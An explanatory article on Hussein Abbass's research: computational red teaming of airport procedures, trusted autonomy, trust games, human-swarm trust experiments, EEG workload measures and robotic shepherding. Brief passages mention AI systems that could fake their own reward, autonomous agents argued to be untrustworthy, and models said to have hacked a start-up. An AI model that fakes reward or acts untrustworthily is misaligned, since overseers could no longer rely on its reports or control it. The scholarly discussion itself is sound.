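# Hussein Abbass on trusted autonomy and human-machine teaming in defence AI

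## Abbass's career, from optimisation to trusted autonomy

Hussein Abbass is a professor in the School of Systems and Computing at UNSW Canberra, the University of New South Wales campus at the Australian Defence Force Academy. He works on artificial intelligence for settings where a mistake can be fatal, mainly air traffic control and defence. Most of his recent research concerns when people and autonomous machines can safely depend on each other, a field he calls trusted autonomy. He came to it from optimisation, the search for the best solution to a problem where possible solutions can be scored, and that background influenced much of his later work.

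Abbass earned his first degree at Cairo University in 1990 and stayed on to study operations research, the mathematics of planning and allocation. His 1995 research master's was on a style of programming in which the user states the conditions a solution must meet and the computer searches for one. He then took a second master's, in AI, at the University of Edinburgh, where his 1997 thesis on networks of heat exchangers won the prize for the best AI thesis of the year. He was writing up a doctorate at Cairo when he dropped it to start another at Queensland University of Technology in Brisbane, on data mining for the dairy industry. He called this move a serious risk in an interview with IEEE Computational Intelligence Magazine (2020). He had to learn animal genetics from scratch for the new doctorate, which included algorithms for optimising the genetic material of dairy cattle for several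 objectives at once.

He finished in 2000 and joined UNSW Canberra the same year. His website lists his later posts as director of the university's Defence and Security Applications Research Centre from 2006 to 2010, full professor from 2007, and visiting professor at an air traffic research institute in Singapore for much of 2026. According to the site, he turned in 2012 to human-swarm teaming, in which one or a few people work with many simple, partly self-directing machines, and in 2014 to trusted autonomy. The Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), a large professional society, made him a Fellow in 2020 for his earlier work, citing his "contributions to evolutionary learning and optimization".

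### Evolutionary search with several goals

Evolutionary computation solves problems by breeding candidate solutions. A program starts with a random population of them, each written as a string of numbers. It gives every candidate a score, called its fitness, and keeps the better ones. It then makes new candidates by swapping segments between two parents (crossover) and changing a few numbers at random (mutation). The program repeats this process with each new generation, often a hundred times or more. The method needs only a way to score an answer, not a formula for the problem, so it is useful when a plan can be judged only by simulating it.

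Most practical problems have more than one objective. The descent path into an airport that saves the most fuel, for example, is seldom the one that keeps the most noise away from houses. An engineer could combine the objectives into a weighted sum, but would have to choose the weights before seeing the options. Multi-objective search postpones that choice by comparing candidates through dominance. If every objective *f* is to be minimised, candidate *x* dominates candidate *y* when *f*(*x*) ≤ *f*(*y*) on all the objectives and *f*(*x*) < *f*(*y*) on at least one. The candidates that no other dominates form the Pareto front, named after the economist Vilfredo Pareto, and a person chooses among them.

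In 2002, Abbass and his UNSW colleague Ruhul Sarker published an algorithm of this kind, Pareto differential evolution, which finds a whole front of trade-offs in one run. Differential evolution builds a new candidate from three old ones by adding a scaled difference between two of them to the third, so child = *a* + *F*(*b* − *c*), where *F* sets the size of the step. The steps are large while the population is spread out and shrink as the candidates draw together. The Pareto version breeds only from candidates that no other candidate dominates, and a child enters the population only if it dominates its main parent.

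### Computational red teaming

Abbass told IEEE Computational Intelligence Magazine that his funded work in the first twelve years after his doctorate dealt with two kinds of problem. Some were well-structured problems in air traffic control and robotics, where he could apply optimisation and simulation directly. The others were "wicked" problems in long-term planning, strategy and the evaluation of new concepts, where people may not agree on what a good answer looks like. He proposed computational red teaming for the wicked problems. By his own assessment, it later became a common technology in cyber security, though human red teams had been probing computer networks long before.

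Red teaming began as a military practice in which one group plays the enemy and attacks its own side's plan before a real enemy can. People can be very good at this, but they are slow and try only the attacks that occur to them. Computational red teaming gives part of the job to a simulation and a search algorithm. In *Computational Red Teaming: Past, Present and Future*, Abbass, Bender, Gaidow and Whitbread (2011) based their case for it on computational intelligence and multi-agent systems. Computational intelligence is a family of methods that includes evolutionary search and can explore very large spaces quickly. In multi-agent systems, many software actors each follow their own rules.

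A cycle starts with the plan or procedure under test, the "blue" side, written so that a simulator can run it. The analyst then encodes problems the plan might face, the "red" side, as strings of numbers. The search proposes some of these problems, the simulator runs the plan against them, and a score records how badly the plan did. The search then breeds new problems, favouring those that did the most damage. Finally, the analyst looks for patterns across all the runs, because knowing where a plan is weak is more useful to a planner than knowing a single worst case.

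*Discovering Delay Patterns in Arrival Traffic with Dynamic Continuous Descent Approaches*, by Alam, Zhao and colleagues including Abbass, took a model of Sydney airport through such a cycle in 2011. Eurocontrol, the European air traffic organisation, partly funded the work. The paper tested a new landing procedure. In a continuous descent, an aircraft comes down without level stretches and with its engines near idle, which saves fuel and cuts noise. The dynamic version computes a separate route for each aircraft as it arrives. The software divides the last 25 nautical miles into five rings of waypoints, enumerates every route the aircraft could fly, and selects one based on distance and fuel burn. Earlier studies had looked at such descents only in the air, but Alam and colleagues wanted to know what happened when something went wrong on the ground.

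Two populations evolved side by side, one of traffic scenarios and one of ground scenarios. A traffic scenario had twelve numbers. One controlled the average gap between arrivals, from 45 to 90 seconds, two controlled the direction the flights came from and how widely they spread, three controlled the mix of light, medium and heavy aircraft, and six controlled the odds of using each runway. The software turned each set of twelve numbers into 100 flights. A ground scenario had ten events, each starting in the first three hours and lasting up to two hours. Each event put one runway, taxiway or gate into one of seven states, ranging from fully open to closed, with partial restrictions such as "medium aircraft only" in between.

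Neither population means anything alone, because a closed taxiway matters only if somebody wants to use it. The algorithm therefore took turns. It paired each traffic scenario with a randomly chosen ground scenario, ran the pair in the group's air traffic simulator, and credited the result to the traffic scenario. The best traffic scenario then became the partner for every ground scenario, and the roles switched back and forth for 100 generations. Fitness was the average delay per flight:

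Delay = (1/100) × Σ (actual arrival time − estimated arrival time)

with the sum running over the 100 flights, from a point well outside the airport to the gate. Both populations worked to raise this number. The study thus departs from the usual picture of red against blue: traffic and ground events cooperated as attackers, and the landing procedure, which did not evolve, was the target.

By the end of the runs, the best traffic scenarios had converged on one arrival about every 52 seconds, give or take 6, with most flights coming from the south-east. Taxiway C held up the most aircraft and accounted for the most delay, and taxiway G and runway 16R also ranked high. The types of event changed too. In the example that Alam and colleagues print from the last generation, four of the ten events restricted a resource to medium aircraft, up from two of ten at the start, and only one was a complete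 closure. A human planner would probably have started with complete closures, so findings like this justify the method.

The map needs careful reading, though, because Alam and colleagues added up delays over all generations and all runs. A resource that the search kept returning to will therefore look worse than one it rarely tried, regardless of how fragile each really is. Delays from the three main causes grew over the generations, which suggests the search worked, but the study didn't include randomly drawn scenarios for comparison, so it is unclear how much the evolution added. The paper also contains two slips that would matter to an airport. A runway listed as a bottleneck is 16R in the results but 16L in the abstract and conclusion, and the conclusion treats the "medium aircraft only" event as a closure *to* medium aircraft, which is the reverse.

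That study scored only delay. Zhao (2012), in *On Dynamic Capacity-Demand Balance in the Terminal Area*, a doctoral thesis Abbass co-supervised, added a measure of collision risk and used multi-objective optimisation to find airspace designs that cope better with problems on the ground. This gave the blue side a way to respond to what the red side had found. The search produced a range of trade-offs between efficiency and safety, from which an analyst could choose according to how badly the airport needed the capacity. Two journal papers on related problems followed in 2013, one on weak points in the network linking ground and air and one on tipping points in collision risk. *An Airspace Collision Risk Simulator for Safety Assessment* (Tang, Alam and Abbass, 2019) continued this work by modelling how collision risk builds up in an airspace and where it becomes critical.

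A serious limit of all this work is that the search can find only failures the simulation can represent. The Sydney model, for example, treated each runway direction as an independent resource, although 16R and 34L are the two ends of the same runway. Debris on the real runway would close both directions at once, but in the model that required two separate events to coincide. A misheard clearance or a tired controller could not appear at all, because no number in either string represented one. Running the search for more generations would not help. Somebody has to think of the missing failure and build it into the simulator, so the method still depends on human imagination.

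The AI industry now usually uses "red teaming" in a different sense, to mean attempts to make a model misbehave. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) criticises that practice for concentrating on flaws in individual models and neglecting what emerges when models, users and their surroundings interact. Abbass and his co-authors started with the whole system and found the person in it the hardest component to simulate.

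So Abbass and his colleagues began to include people in their work. *Computational Red Teaming for Correction of Traffic Events*, a 2013 paper by Amin, Tang and colleagues with Abbass as last author, applied red teaming to experiments with human participants in real-time air traffic simulations. An experimenter who wants to see how someone handles a particular event can't easily ensure that it occurs, because the traffic may not develop as scripted. Abbass went further in his 2015 book, *Computational Red Teaming*, which presents the method as a general science of risk. One of the book's three case studies feeds data from human brains into decisions in real time. The 2020 magazine interview includes a photograph of him at Eurocontrol's research centre in France, injecting gel into an electrode on a participant's head.

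### Autonomy, trust and trusted autonomy

Optimisation does not answer the question of what an operator and the machine they are wired to are entitled to expect of each other. Abbass, Scholz and Reid (2018) tried to settle the vocabulary for discussing it in *Foundations of Trusted Autonomy*. Abbass's co-editors, Jason Scholz and Darryn Reid, were at the Defence Science and Technology Group, the Australian government's defence research body.

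Their introduction starts by describing autonomy as an agent acting in an environment. They consider this too weak and add persistence, meaning that the agent must survive what the environment does to it. By this definition, a robot whose first move destroys it is not autonomous. They then break action into intent (the state the agent wants), awareness (its picture of how things stand) and capability (what it can do to change that picture). The agent chooses a capability based on the gap between its awareness and its intent, and acts to close that gap.

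Taken literally, that definition would include a thermostat, which switches on the heating when its reading differs from its target. The introduction addresses this only later, when it distinguishes automation, which is enough where the environment holds no real uncertainty, from autonomy, which is for conditions the designer could not specify in advance. The distinction is sensible, but it makes autonomy a matter of degree and setting, so the same drone could count as automated over an empty test range and autonomous over a battlefield.

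Abbass and colleagues also argue that an autonomous machine can still need others. They quote a 2012 report by the US Defense Science Board, an advisory panel to the Pentagon, which held that people supervise all autonomous systems at some level and recommended that the military stop ranking machines by "levels of autonomy". They borrow from popular psychology the idea that people mature from dependence through independence to interdependence. An interdependent machine works with others but can fall back on its own resources if it loses contact, as it must when an enemy jams its radios. They want to avoid co-dependence, in which damage to one partner disables the rest.

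In the introduction, the editors offer no single precise definition of trust and doubt that anyone will settle on one. For the purposes of Abbass's research, trust can mean a willingness to depend on another agent while exposed to the harm that agent could do. This attitude differs from reliance, which is the observable act of using or following a machine's output. An operator may distrust a system but still rely on it because she has no time to do the job herself.

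The introduction takes a firm position on method. Most researchers start from trust between people and carry over whatever seems to fit machines. Abbass and colleagues accept this approach where the aim is only to get people to accept a machine. But in what they call the ultimate form of a trusted autonomous system, both parties are autonomous, and each must establish trust in itself and then in the other. The machine has to judge the person too, and we cannot learn how a machine could do that by studying human friendship. Abbass had already co-written a paper on a mathematical trust game in 2015, and experiments on people's trust in swarms followed in 2020.

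The argument is good, but the book follows it only partly. To break with the usual order, the editors open their section on trust with a chapter that they say leads into the machine's perspective. But the chapter, by Michael Lewis, Katia Sycara and Phillip Walker, mostly reviews how far people trust robots, and why they tend to overuse automation in some conditions and underuse it in others. It remains largely open how a machine should decide whether to trust its operator.

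*Foundations of Trusted Autonomy* has 21 chapters in three parts. The first covers AI techniques that an autonomous agent might use, the second covers trust, and the third covers what an agent needs, such as its own motives or a theory of itself, to cope with an uncertain world and still deserve trust. The contributors' views differ, and their conclusions are their own, not Abbass's. Tom Everitt and Marcus Hutter present AIXI, an idealised agent that maximises reward in theory but that no computer could run exactly, and ask whether anyone could trust such a machine if it could rewrite itself or fake its own reward. The philosopher S. Kate Devitt divides trustworthiness into competence and integrity. She supposes that trust in a machine peaks when it is about as competent as a human and declines if it is less or more competent.

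Selmer Bringsjord and Naveen Sundar Govindarajulu state a theorem that an artificial agent which is both autonomous and creative will tend to be untrustworthy from the standpoint of a rational, fully informed observer, and they prove it with an automated theorem prover. They call the theorem naive, and it depends on their formal definitions of "autonomous", "creative" and "untrustworthy", so a reader who rejects those definitions can reject the result. If it holds even roughly, making a machine more autonomous works against making it trustworthy, and the safeguards have to come from outside the agent. In their summary, Abbass and colleagues likewise treat the result as a case for engineered protections and for legal and ethical limits on what such agents may do.

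### Editor of an IEEE journal

Abbass was the founding editor-in-chief of *IEEE Transactions on Artificial Intelligence* from 2020 to 2024. He told *IEEE Computational Intelligence Magazine* that within five years he wanted the journal to be where both specialists and the public went to understand new work in AI. He gave authors an optimiser's advice to state their assumptions and explain when their method will fail, because no algorithm is best on every class of problem. His editorials for the journal included "What is artificial intelligence?" in 2021 and "Future Directions in Artificial Intelligence Research" in 2024.

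In the interview, given as he took the job, he also said that attempts to replicate human intelligence belonged to the AI of the past. He expected the future to lie in distributed systems designed with their social responsibilities in mind and able to fit into human society. He thought the technology had too much momentum for anyone to stop it, and it saddened him that some people were frightening others away from it instead of teaching them to design it well. Six years later, the recent opinion pieces on his UNSW research profile were about OpenAI models that had hacked a technology start-up and about an AI "kill switch" act.

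## Trust between people and machines, in theory and in experiments

In *Trusted Autonomy and Cognitive Cyber Symbiosis*, Abbass, Petraki and colleagues (2015) describe trust as a social contract in which one agent, the truster, delegates a task to another, the trustee, and accepts the risk of being let down. By taking the task, the trustee promises, openly or tacitly, to be trustworthy. Either agent can be a person or a machine.

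### What each side must know

Abbass and his co-authors hold that nobody can properly trust a machine that has no concept of trust. In their view, a person who depends on such a machine only has confidence in its performance, and if it fails, people blame the manufacturer. They call this distinction between trust and confidence a guiding principle and accept that other researchers may define it differently. Abbass himself later used "trust" more broadly, in experiments that measured people's trust in simulated swarms that did little more than make recommendations.

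The trustee also takes a risk, because a truster might hand over a task as a trick to waste the trustee's time or weaken it. A military drone faces a similar risk when an enemy takes over its control station and sends it plausible orders. Trust between an operator and a drone can be justified in one direction but not the other, so Abbass and colleagues split two-way trust into two one-way relationships and model each separately.

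Before one agent delegates a task to another, each must also know something about the other. The delegator must know that the other agent can do the task. The other agent must communicate its abilities and be free to accept or reject the task. Few commanders would object to a drone that declines a mission because it lacks the fuel. It is much harder to say when a drone should decline because it doubts the person giving the order, and the definition does not settle that.

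The 2015 paper also uses a small game to separate trust from trustworthiness. If the truster delegates and the trustee delivers, the truster gains *G* and the trustee gains *Z*. If the trustee defects, the truster loses *R* and the trustee gets *W*, which is more than *Z*. If the truster doesn't delegate, both get nothing. The truster's temptation to delegate is *G*, and the trustee's temptation to defect is *W* − *Z*. A trustee that resists a large temptation shows great trustworthiness. An operator who gives an excellent drone a trivial task shows little trust, because little is at stake.

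Abbass (2019), in *Social Integration of Artificial Intelligence*, added a formula from risk assessment:

Vulnerability = *f*(capability, opportunity, intent)

A more capable trustee can do more damage. The truster gives it the opportunity by delegating to it, and its intent determines whether it takes that opportunity. For a machine, Abbass equates capability with its level of automation, meaning what it can do, and opportunity with its level of autonomy, meaning the freedom and authority people give it. A machine with more freedom than capability will disappoint the people who over-rely on it, while one with more capability than freedom is an expensive waste. The machine is trustworthy when the two levels match and its intent is aligned with the human's.

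That proviso is important because, as Abbass notes, a learning machine's intent can change as it interacts with the world. The formula also has no common scale for comparing automation with autonomy, so it is more useful as a checklist than as a calculation.

### Dividing the work

Abbass lists three ways for a designer to permanently divide work between people and machines: giving each function to whichever performs it better, automating everything possible and leaving people the rest, or automating only where it is cost-effective. All three treat the person as another component and can leave people with dull, leftover tasks. They also depend on the same person or machine suiting a function throughout a mission, although people tire and conditions change.

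Adaptive allocation moves functions between operator and machine during the mission. The trigger can be a critical event, a continuous measurement such as workload (the mental demand of the task), or a model that predicts when the operator will be overloaded. In *Towards Bi-Directional Communication in Human-Swarm Teaming*, a survey from Abbass's research group, Hussein, Ghignone and colleagues (2018) compared ways of deciding on a change. An overloaded operator has little time to delegate and may decide too late, while software can annoy or disrupt the operator with a badly timed change. The researchers favoured having both contribute to the decision. They also warned of complacency, since an operator who has watched a swarm succeed repeatedly is unlikely to notice when it starts to fail.

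Someone or something must also have the authority to approve a change. Abbass bases the choice of who should have it on the time available, whether the person or the machine has the skill to judge, and how severe the consequences could be. His example is an autopilot that detects bad weather it cannot handle. With five minutes' warning, the pilot can get over the surprise, understand the situation and take control. Five seconds would not be enough, so the designer must decide in advance what the machine should do.

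Abbass rates human control as low when AI interprets the data, chooses the action and carries it out, and a person only gives final approval. Without an explanation, that person does not understand the reasons for the decision but may still have to answer for it.

To manage this, Abbass proposed software go-betweens called "e-cookies". An e-cookie would infer the operator's workload, attention and emotion from signals such as brain activity, heart rate, eye movements and voice. It would also track the state of the task and the machine, and learn when to move functions between operator and machine. It would hand some of the machine's functions to the operator if someone hacked the machine, and move functions to the machine if the operator's identity suddenly looked suspicious. The proposal outlines how a machine might assess the person it works with, but an attacker who took over the e-cookie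 could control the division of work on both sides. People would therefore first need grounds for trusting the e-cookie.

### A trust game for many players

Abbass, Greenwood and Petraki (2018), in *The N-Player Trust Game and its Replicator Dynamics*, extended the study of trust from a pair to a population, using a game that dates from 2015. Each player chooses in advance to be a truster, a trustworthy trustee or an untrustworthy trustee. Every truster pays in a fixed sum, *tv*, and the trustees split the pool equally. A trustworthy trustee returns *R*1 times its share to the trusters and keeps the same amount for itself. An untrustworthy one keeps *R*2 times its share and returns nothing.

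The multipliers must satisfy 1 < *R*1 < *R*2 < 2*R*1. Cheating therefore pays the individual trustee more, but honest trustees create more wealth overall. With *x*₁ trusters, *x*₂ trustworthy trustees and *x*₃ untrustworthy ones, the payoffs are as follows. The last column uses a population of twelve and *tv* = 10, *R*1 = 6 and *R*2 = 8, values that Abbass and colleagues use in their plots.

| Strategy | Net payoff per player | With 8 trusters, 3 trustworthy and 1 untrustworthy |
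|---|---|---|
| Truster | *tv* × (*R*1 × *x*₂/(*x*₂ + *x*₃) − 1) | 35 |
| Trustworthy trustee | *R*1 × *tv* × *x*₁/(*x*₂ + *x*₃) | 120 |
| Untrustworthy trustee | *R*2 × *tv* × *x*₁/(*x*₂ + *x*₃) | 160 |

The eight trusters pay in a total of 80, so each of the four trustees receives 20. The three honest trustees return 120 each, so each truster gets back 45 on a stake of 10. The group ends up with 800. If the cheat turned honest, it would lose 40, but each truster would gain 15 and the group's total would rise to 880. The highest possible total for twelve players is 1,210, with eleven trusters and one honest trustee. If everyone is an untrustworthy trustee, nobody pays in and the total is zero, yet this is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that no player can do better by switching strategy alone.

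To see how such a population changes over time, Abbass and colleagues used replicator dynamics, a standard model in which strategies that earn more than the average spread. If *y* is a strategy's share of a very large population, *f* its payoff and *f̄* the average payoff, then

d*y*/d*t* = *y*(*f* − *f̄*)

Untrustworthy trustees, or cheats, earn *R*2/*R*1 times as much as honest ones, a third more in the example, so their share of trustees grows as long as any trusters remain. Trusters earn less as the honest share shrinks, and they lose money once it falls below 1/*R*1, or one in six in the example. The trusters eventually die out, however few cheats there are at the start. Once they are gone, every payoff is zero and nobody has a reason to switch, so some honest trustees survive.

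Only a population with no cheats avoids this. It settles where trusters make up (*R*1 − 1)/(2*R*1 − 1) of the players, about 45% in the example, because trusters keep switching to the trustee role, which has the higher payoff, until the two payoffs are equal. The average payoff is then 50, well short of the best outcome of nearly 110, which would require almost everyone in a large population to be a truster.

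The game is a warning to designers about any system in which cheats earn more than honest agents and nobody can detect, avoid or punish them. It applies much less to one operator working with one drone. The players have no memory or reputations, and they can switch roles to copy whoever is doing best, whereas an operator and a drone cannot switch roles. Lim and Masuda (2023), in *To Trust or Not to Trust*, changed that rule so that trusters learn only from trusters and trustees only from trustees, and they also allowed trusters to withhold their money. In their version, the outcome depends on the shape of the payoffs and on the incentives an institution provides, and rewarding trustees could be enough to promote trust cheaply. The collapse that Abbass and colleagues found thus follows from the rules of their game, which a designer can change.

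### From transparency to understanding

The trusters in the game cannot tell which trustees are honest, but operators of real machines may be able to tell which machines to trust if the machines show enough of what they are doing. In *Human-Swarm-Teaming Transparency and Trust Architecture*, Hepworth, Baxter and colleagues (2021), with Abbass as last author, complained that researchers use "transparency" widely but define it poorly, and often treat interpretability and explainability as the same thing. They made transparency the overarching concept and placed interpretability, explainability and predictability under it. The US Office of Naval Research's global arm funded the work.

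An operator might read a swarm's display correctly (interpretability) and learn why the swarm turned north (explainability), yet have no idea what it will do next (predictability). Providing only one of these does not make the swarm transparent. Hepworth and colleagues see transparency as a way to improve situation awareness, the operator's grasp of what is happening and what is about to happen, which in turn supports trustworthy teamwork.

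In a 2024 editorial, Abbass proposed going further, from explainable to "understandable" AI, which shifts attention from the software to the person using it. An accurate explanation can still be useless to a tired operator who has ten seconds to read it, so finding out whether an explanation works depends partly on experiments with people.

### Two experiments on trusting a swarm

Aya Hussein, Sondoss Elsawah and Abbass ran two experiments on how people decide when to follow a swarm's advice. In the first, reported in *Trust Mediating Reliability–Reliance Relationship in Supervisory Control of Human–Swarm Interactions* (2020), 32 people supervised a swarm of drones on foraging missions. The swarm recommended whether to collect each potential target, and the participant accepted or rejected the advice. The researchers varied how reliable the recommendations were and tracked the participants'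 trust and their reliance on the advice.

Hussein and colleagues wanted to know whether a machine's reliability changes people's behaviour by changing their trust, or whether people respond directly to reliability, with trust as a by-product. Earlier experiments had produced conflicting results. Using a mediation analysis, which estimates how much of one variable's effect passes through another, they found that trust played a significant role. They concluded that trust can help predict how much people will rely on a machine.

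The experimenters controlled reliability but not trust, so the evidence that trust affects reliance is weaker than the evidence that reliability affects trust. Something else that changed with reliability, such as participants' confidence in their own judgement, could have affected both trust and reliance. Researchers also usually have to measure trust by asking people about it, and people's answers may not match what they would do with lives at stake.

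Participants were more likely to accept good recommendations from a reliable swarm, but less likely to reject bad ones. Missions did not necessarily go worse as a result, because a reliable swarm gives less bad advice. Suppose one swarm makes 40 errors and its operator catches 30, while a better swarm makes 10 and its operator catches 4. The second operator catches a smaller share of the errors, but only 6 get through instead of 10. Failing to reject bad advice is most dangerous where a single missed error could be a disaster.

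The second experiment, reported in *The reliability and transparency bases of trust in human-swarm interaction* (Hussein, Elsawah and Abbass, 2020), tested a possible remedy. It again had 32 participants, who worked with a swarm at different levels of reliability and transparency. Greater trust was associated with more reliance on the swarm and faster responses, whether the trust came from the swarm's reliability or its transparency. But people rejected fewer of the swarm's bad recommendations when their trust rested on reliability, and more when it rested on transparency.

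A plausible reason is that operators can infer from a good record only that the swarm is usually right, while seeing how it works helps them judge the case at hand. Hussein and colleagues concluded that transparency is necessary when humans need to be involved in the decisions, especially if the swarm is highly reliable. Correlations among 32 people in a simulated task are limited evidence for that claim, but they give designers a good reason to test whether operators catch errors, as well as asking whether they trust the system.

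*Meaningful Human Command* (2026), which proposes a model for how soldiers and robots interact, similarly makes calibrated trust a key goal, meaning trust that matches how trustworthy the machine is. It describes transparency as a common practical way to achieve this, but also lists reliability and the setting in which people use the machine as influences on trust. A combat setting is hard to reproduce in a laboratory foraging mission, where the operator is not under fire.

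### Measuring workload to reassign tasks

An operator can trust a swarm to the right degree and still be too busy to supervise it. Questionnaires can measure workload, but answering them interrupts the task or has to wait until it is over. In *Electroencephalographic Workload Indicators During Teleoperation of an Unmanned Aerial Vehicle* (2020), Fernandez Rojas, Debie and colleagues looked for a continuous measure of workload in electroencephalography (EEG), which records the brain's electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp. Abbass conceived and directed the study.

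Sixteen people, aged 22 to 50, each piloted a simulated drone that guided four ground vehicles to a destination only the pilot knew. The researchers made the job harder by degrading the radio link. Video and vehicle data arrived either one or nine seconds late, and the link lost either one or nine video frames per second. Each of the four combinations lasted four minutes and ran twice. Participants rated their workload from 1 to 7 during the task, and a sensor in the computer mouse recorded their heart rate.

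Average ratings rose from 4.4 on the best link to 5.9 on the worst, and heart rate rose from about 72 to 84 beats per minute. Neither measure reliably distinguished the intermediate conditions from each other or from the two extremes. The EEG did somewhat better, distinguishing the worst link from each of the other three. A simple classifier using 19 EEG features, each the strength of one frequency band at one electrode, was about 82% accurate at identifying which of the four conditions a person was in, compared with 25% for guessing.

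That figure probably overstates how well the method works. The researchers cut the recordings into ten-second windows that overlapped by half, then kept 30% of the data for testing. If they split the windows at random, many test windows shared five seconds of signal with a training window. They also reported no test on a person whose recordings the classifier had not seen. The classifier learned to recognise radio conditions, which are not quite the same as levels of workload, because a brain may respond differently to jerky video even when the job feels no harder. The most useful single feature came from an electrode on the left temple, near the jaw muscles. Electrical activity from those muscles can contaminate the frequency band that feature used, although the team did filter the recordings for artefacts.

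Odoh, Landowska and colleagues (2024), in *Performance metrics outperform physiological indicators in robotic teleoperation*, found that performance on the task itself, a simpler signal than EEG, may be the most robust guide to workload. They gave 35 people a remote-control task under different mental and physical demands, and most bodily measures could not pick out high mental workload. A 2025 paper from the UK Atomic Energy Authority, *Control Degradation Outperforms Physiological Measures in Indicating Workload Levels During Robotic Teleoperation*, reached a similar conclusion. Odoh and colleagues measured blood oxygen in the brain instead of electrical activity, so their result does not refute the EEG study. But Fernandez Rojas and colleagues compared EEG only with ratings and heart rate, not with how well people guided the vehicles.

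Abbass wanted such measures for a defence project on remotely operated vehicles, planned for 2017 to 2020 with Australia's Defence Science and Technology Group (DST). The Human Performance Research Network's presentation *Trusted human-autonomy teaming in teleoperations* describes a closed loop. Software collects signals from the operator and the task, estimates the operator's mental state and the state of the environment, and passes both estimates to an "adaptive allocation logic" that reassigns the work. This is close to a practical version of the e-cookie. DST's *Trusted Human-Autonomy Teaming in Teleoperations* adds a live display of the operator's condition, the Human Factors Operational Picture, which combines several kinds of sensor so that it can keep working if one fails.

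The project rested on four linked hypotheses: real-time indicators would be good enough to guide task sharing, task sharing would balance the load, a balanced load would improve missions, and better missions would increase the commander's trust in the machines. The EEG study bears only on the first. Its team analysed the recordings afterwards and left using them to trigger a change in automation for future research. In the last hypothesis, the project's team counted more trust as a benefit, but in the experiments by Hussein and colleagues, people who trusted a swarm for its good results were worse at catching its mistakes.

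## Guiding swarms and teaching machines

One person can steer only a few machines individually. If each drone needs ten seconds of attention every minute, six drones take up all of an operator's time. Simple rules for following neighbours let a swarm hold together without a central controller. But as Abbass and Hunjet (2021) point out in *Smart Shepherding*, these rules don't give the swarm a mission or the operator a way to command it.

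Their solution is shepherding, in which one or a few controlling agents guide a large group, as a dog moves sheep. The chapter opens *Shepherding UxVs for Human-Swarm Teaming* (2021), a book the two men edited, where "UxV" means any uncrewed vehicle. They describe three roles. The farmer understands the mission but can't run as fast as a sheep. The dog can outrun the sheep and carries out the farmer's commands. The sheep don't know the mission and only react to the dog and each other. An operator acting as the farmer only has to direct the dogs, however many sheep there are.

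Abbass and Hunjet expect this to greatly reduce the operator's mental load, which is plausible if the dogs rarely need help. Abbass and Hunjet also see a security benefit, since no sheep stores the destination and a captured one could not reveal it. But this also means that an enemy machine the sheep misidentify as a dog could lead them away.

### The sheepdog's rule

Researchers have tried to automate herding since the 1990s. *A Comprehensive Review of Shepherding as a Bio-inspired Swarm-Robotics Guidance Approach* (Long, Sammut and colleagues, 2020), with Abbass as last author, traces the field back to the Robot Sheepdog Project, whose robot guided a flock of live ducks to a chosen spot. The team used ducks because sheep were too large to experiment with easily.

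Most of the work by Abbass's group builds on a later algorithm from Strömbom, Mann and colleagues (2014), published in *Solving the shepherding problem*. Their simulated sheep mostly stand still until the dog comes within 65 metres. Each sheep then moves one metre per time step in a direction that combines five influences:

Heading = 0.5 × previous heading + 1.05 × towards its neighbours + 2 × away from any sheep within 2 metres + 1 × away from the dog + 0.3 × random

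The dog moves 1.5 metres per step and chooses between two actions. It measures how far the furthest sheep is from the flock's centre and compares that distance with a threshold:

*f*(*N*) = *r* × *N*^(2/3)

Here *N* is the number of sheep and *r* is the distance at which sheep start to push each other away, usually 2 metres. For 64 sheep, *N*^(2/3) is 16, so the threshold is 32 metres. If a sheep has strayed further than that, the dog collects it by heading for a point just behind it, on the side away from the flock. Otherwise the dog drives the flock by heading for a point behind it, on the side away from the destination. The dog stops whenever it comes within 6 metres of a sheep, because getting too close can split the flock.

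The threshold is deliberately loose. Strömbom and colleagues calculate that a perfectly circular flock would need a radius of only *r*√*N*, or 16 metres for 64 sheep. A dog that held the flock to that radius would spend its time gathering sheep at the edges and make little progress.

Real sheepdogs weave from side to side behind a flock, and earlier programmers had written this movement into their software. In this simulation, the weaving emerged because the dog kept leaving the driving position to collect sheep that drifted away at the edges. Strömbom and colleagues compared the simulation with satellite tracking of a working dog and 46 merino sheep in South Australia. The real and simulated dogs spent similar shares of their time driving and collecting. But the researchers had data from only three real runs, and they had set the simulation's parameters to resemble the animals. The match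 shows that the rule can produce this behaviour, but a real dog may be following a different rule.

### Where the rule fails

The rule works only if the sheep bunch together. In simulations with up to 150 sheep, the dog succeeded every time when each sheep was attracted to at least 53% of the flock. When each sheep in a large flock followed only a few neighbours, the flock tended to split into stable groups and the dog rarely succeeded. When Strömbom and colleagues had the dog work only with the 20 sheep nearest to it, it brought in a flock of 201 in 56 of 100 runs. In the failed runs, it typically got stuck between groups. Robots with short-range sensors could easily have the same problem, because each might detect only a few others.

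Abbass's group examined the rule's weaknesses in several papers. In *The Limits of Reactive Shepherding Approaches for Swarm Guidance*, El-Fiqi, Campbell and colleagues (2020) studied "reactive" dogs, which respond to what they sense without planning ahead. Missions failed more often when there were more obstacles or the sheep started further apart.

*Disturbances in Influence of a Shepherding Agent is More Impactful than Sensorial Noise* (2020) found that disturbing the dog's effect on the sheep did more harm than disturbing its sensors. One likely reason is that the dog can correct a bad reading a moment later but has to fetch back sheep that have run the wrong way. Long and colleagues describe a similar result from another group, whose simulated dog began to struggle once the direction in which the sheep fled varied with a standard deviation of 8 degrees.

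### Recognising the flock and planning the route

One way to improve the dog is to let it adapt to the sheep it is herding. Hepworth, Hussein and colleagues (2022) did this in *Contextually Aware Intelligent Control Agents for Heterogeneous Swarms*, which appeared in a journal in 2024. They first tested different versions of collecting and driving on several kinds of swarm and recorded which worked best on each. During a mission, the dog watches the swarm for a while, identifies its type and switches to the version that suits it. It uses measures from a companion paper, *Swarm Analytics* (2022), which need only the sheep's positions and so no extra sensors.

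Hepworth and colleagues compared this adaptive dog with the standard one in 11 scenarios, each with 20 sheep. The adaptive dog succeeded in 74% of missions on average and the standard dog in 64%. All of the gain came from the four scenarios with mixed swarms, whose members responded differently from one another. In those, the adaptive dog averaged 85% and the standard dog 55%. In the seven scenarios where all the sheep were alike, the adaptive dog did slightly worse, at 67% against 69%, and in one of them it succeeded in only 20% of trials, against 60% for the standard dog. Each dog had only ten trials per scenario, so single results like that one are unreliable. The overall pattern makes sense, because a standard dog already suits a uniform flock fairly well and a dog that tries to identify the flock can get it wrong.

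The adaptive dog usually finished faster, but its sheep travelled further. For robots, that would mean using more battery power.

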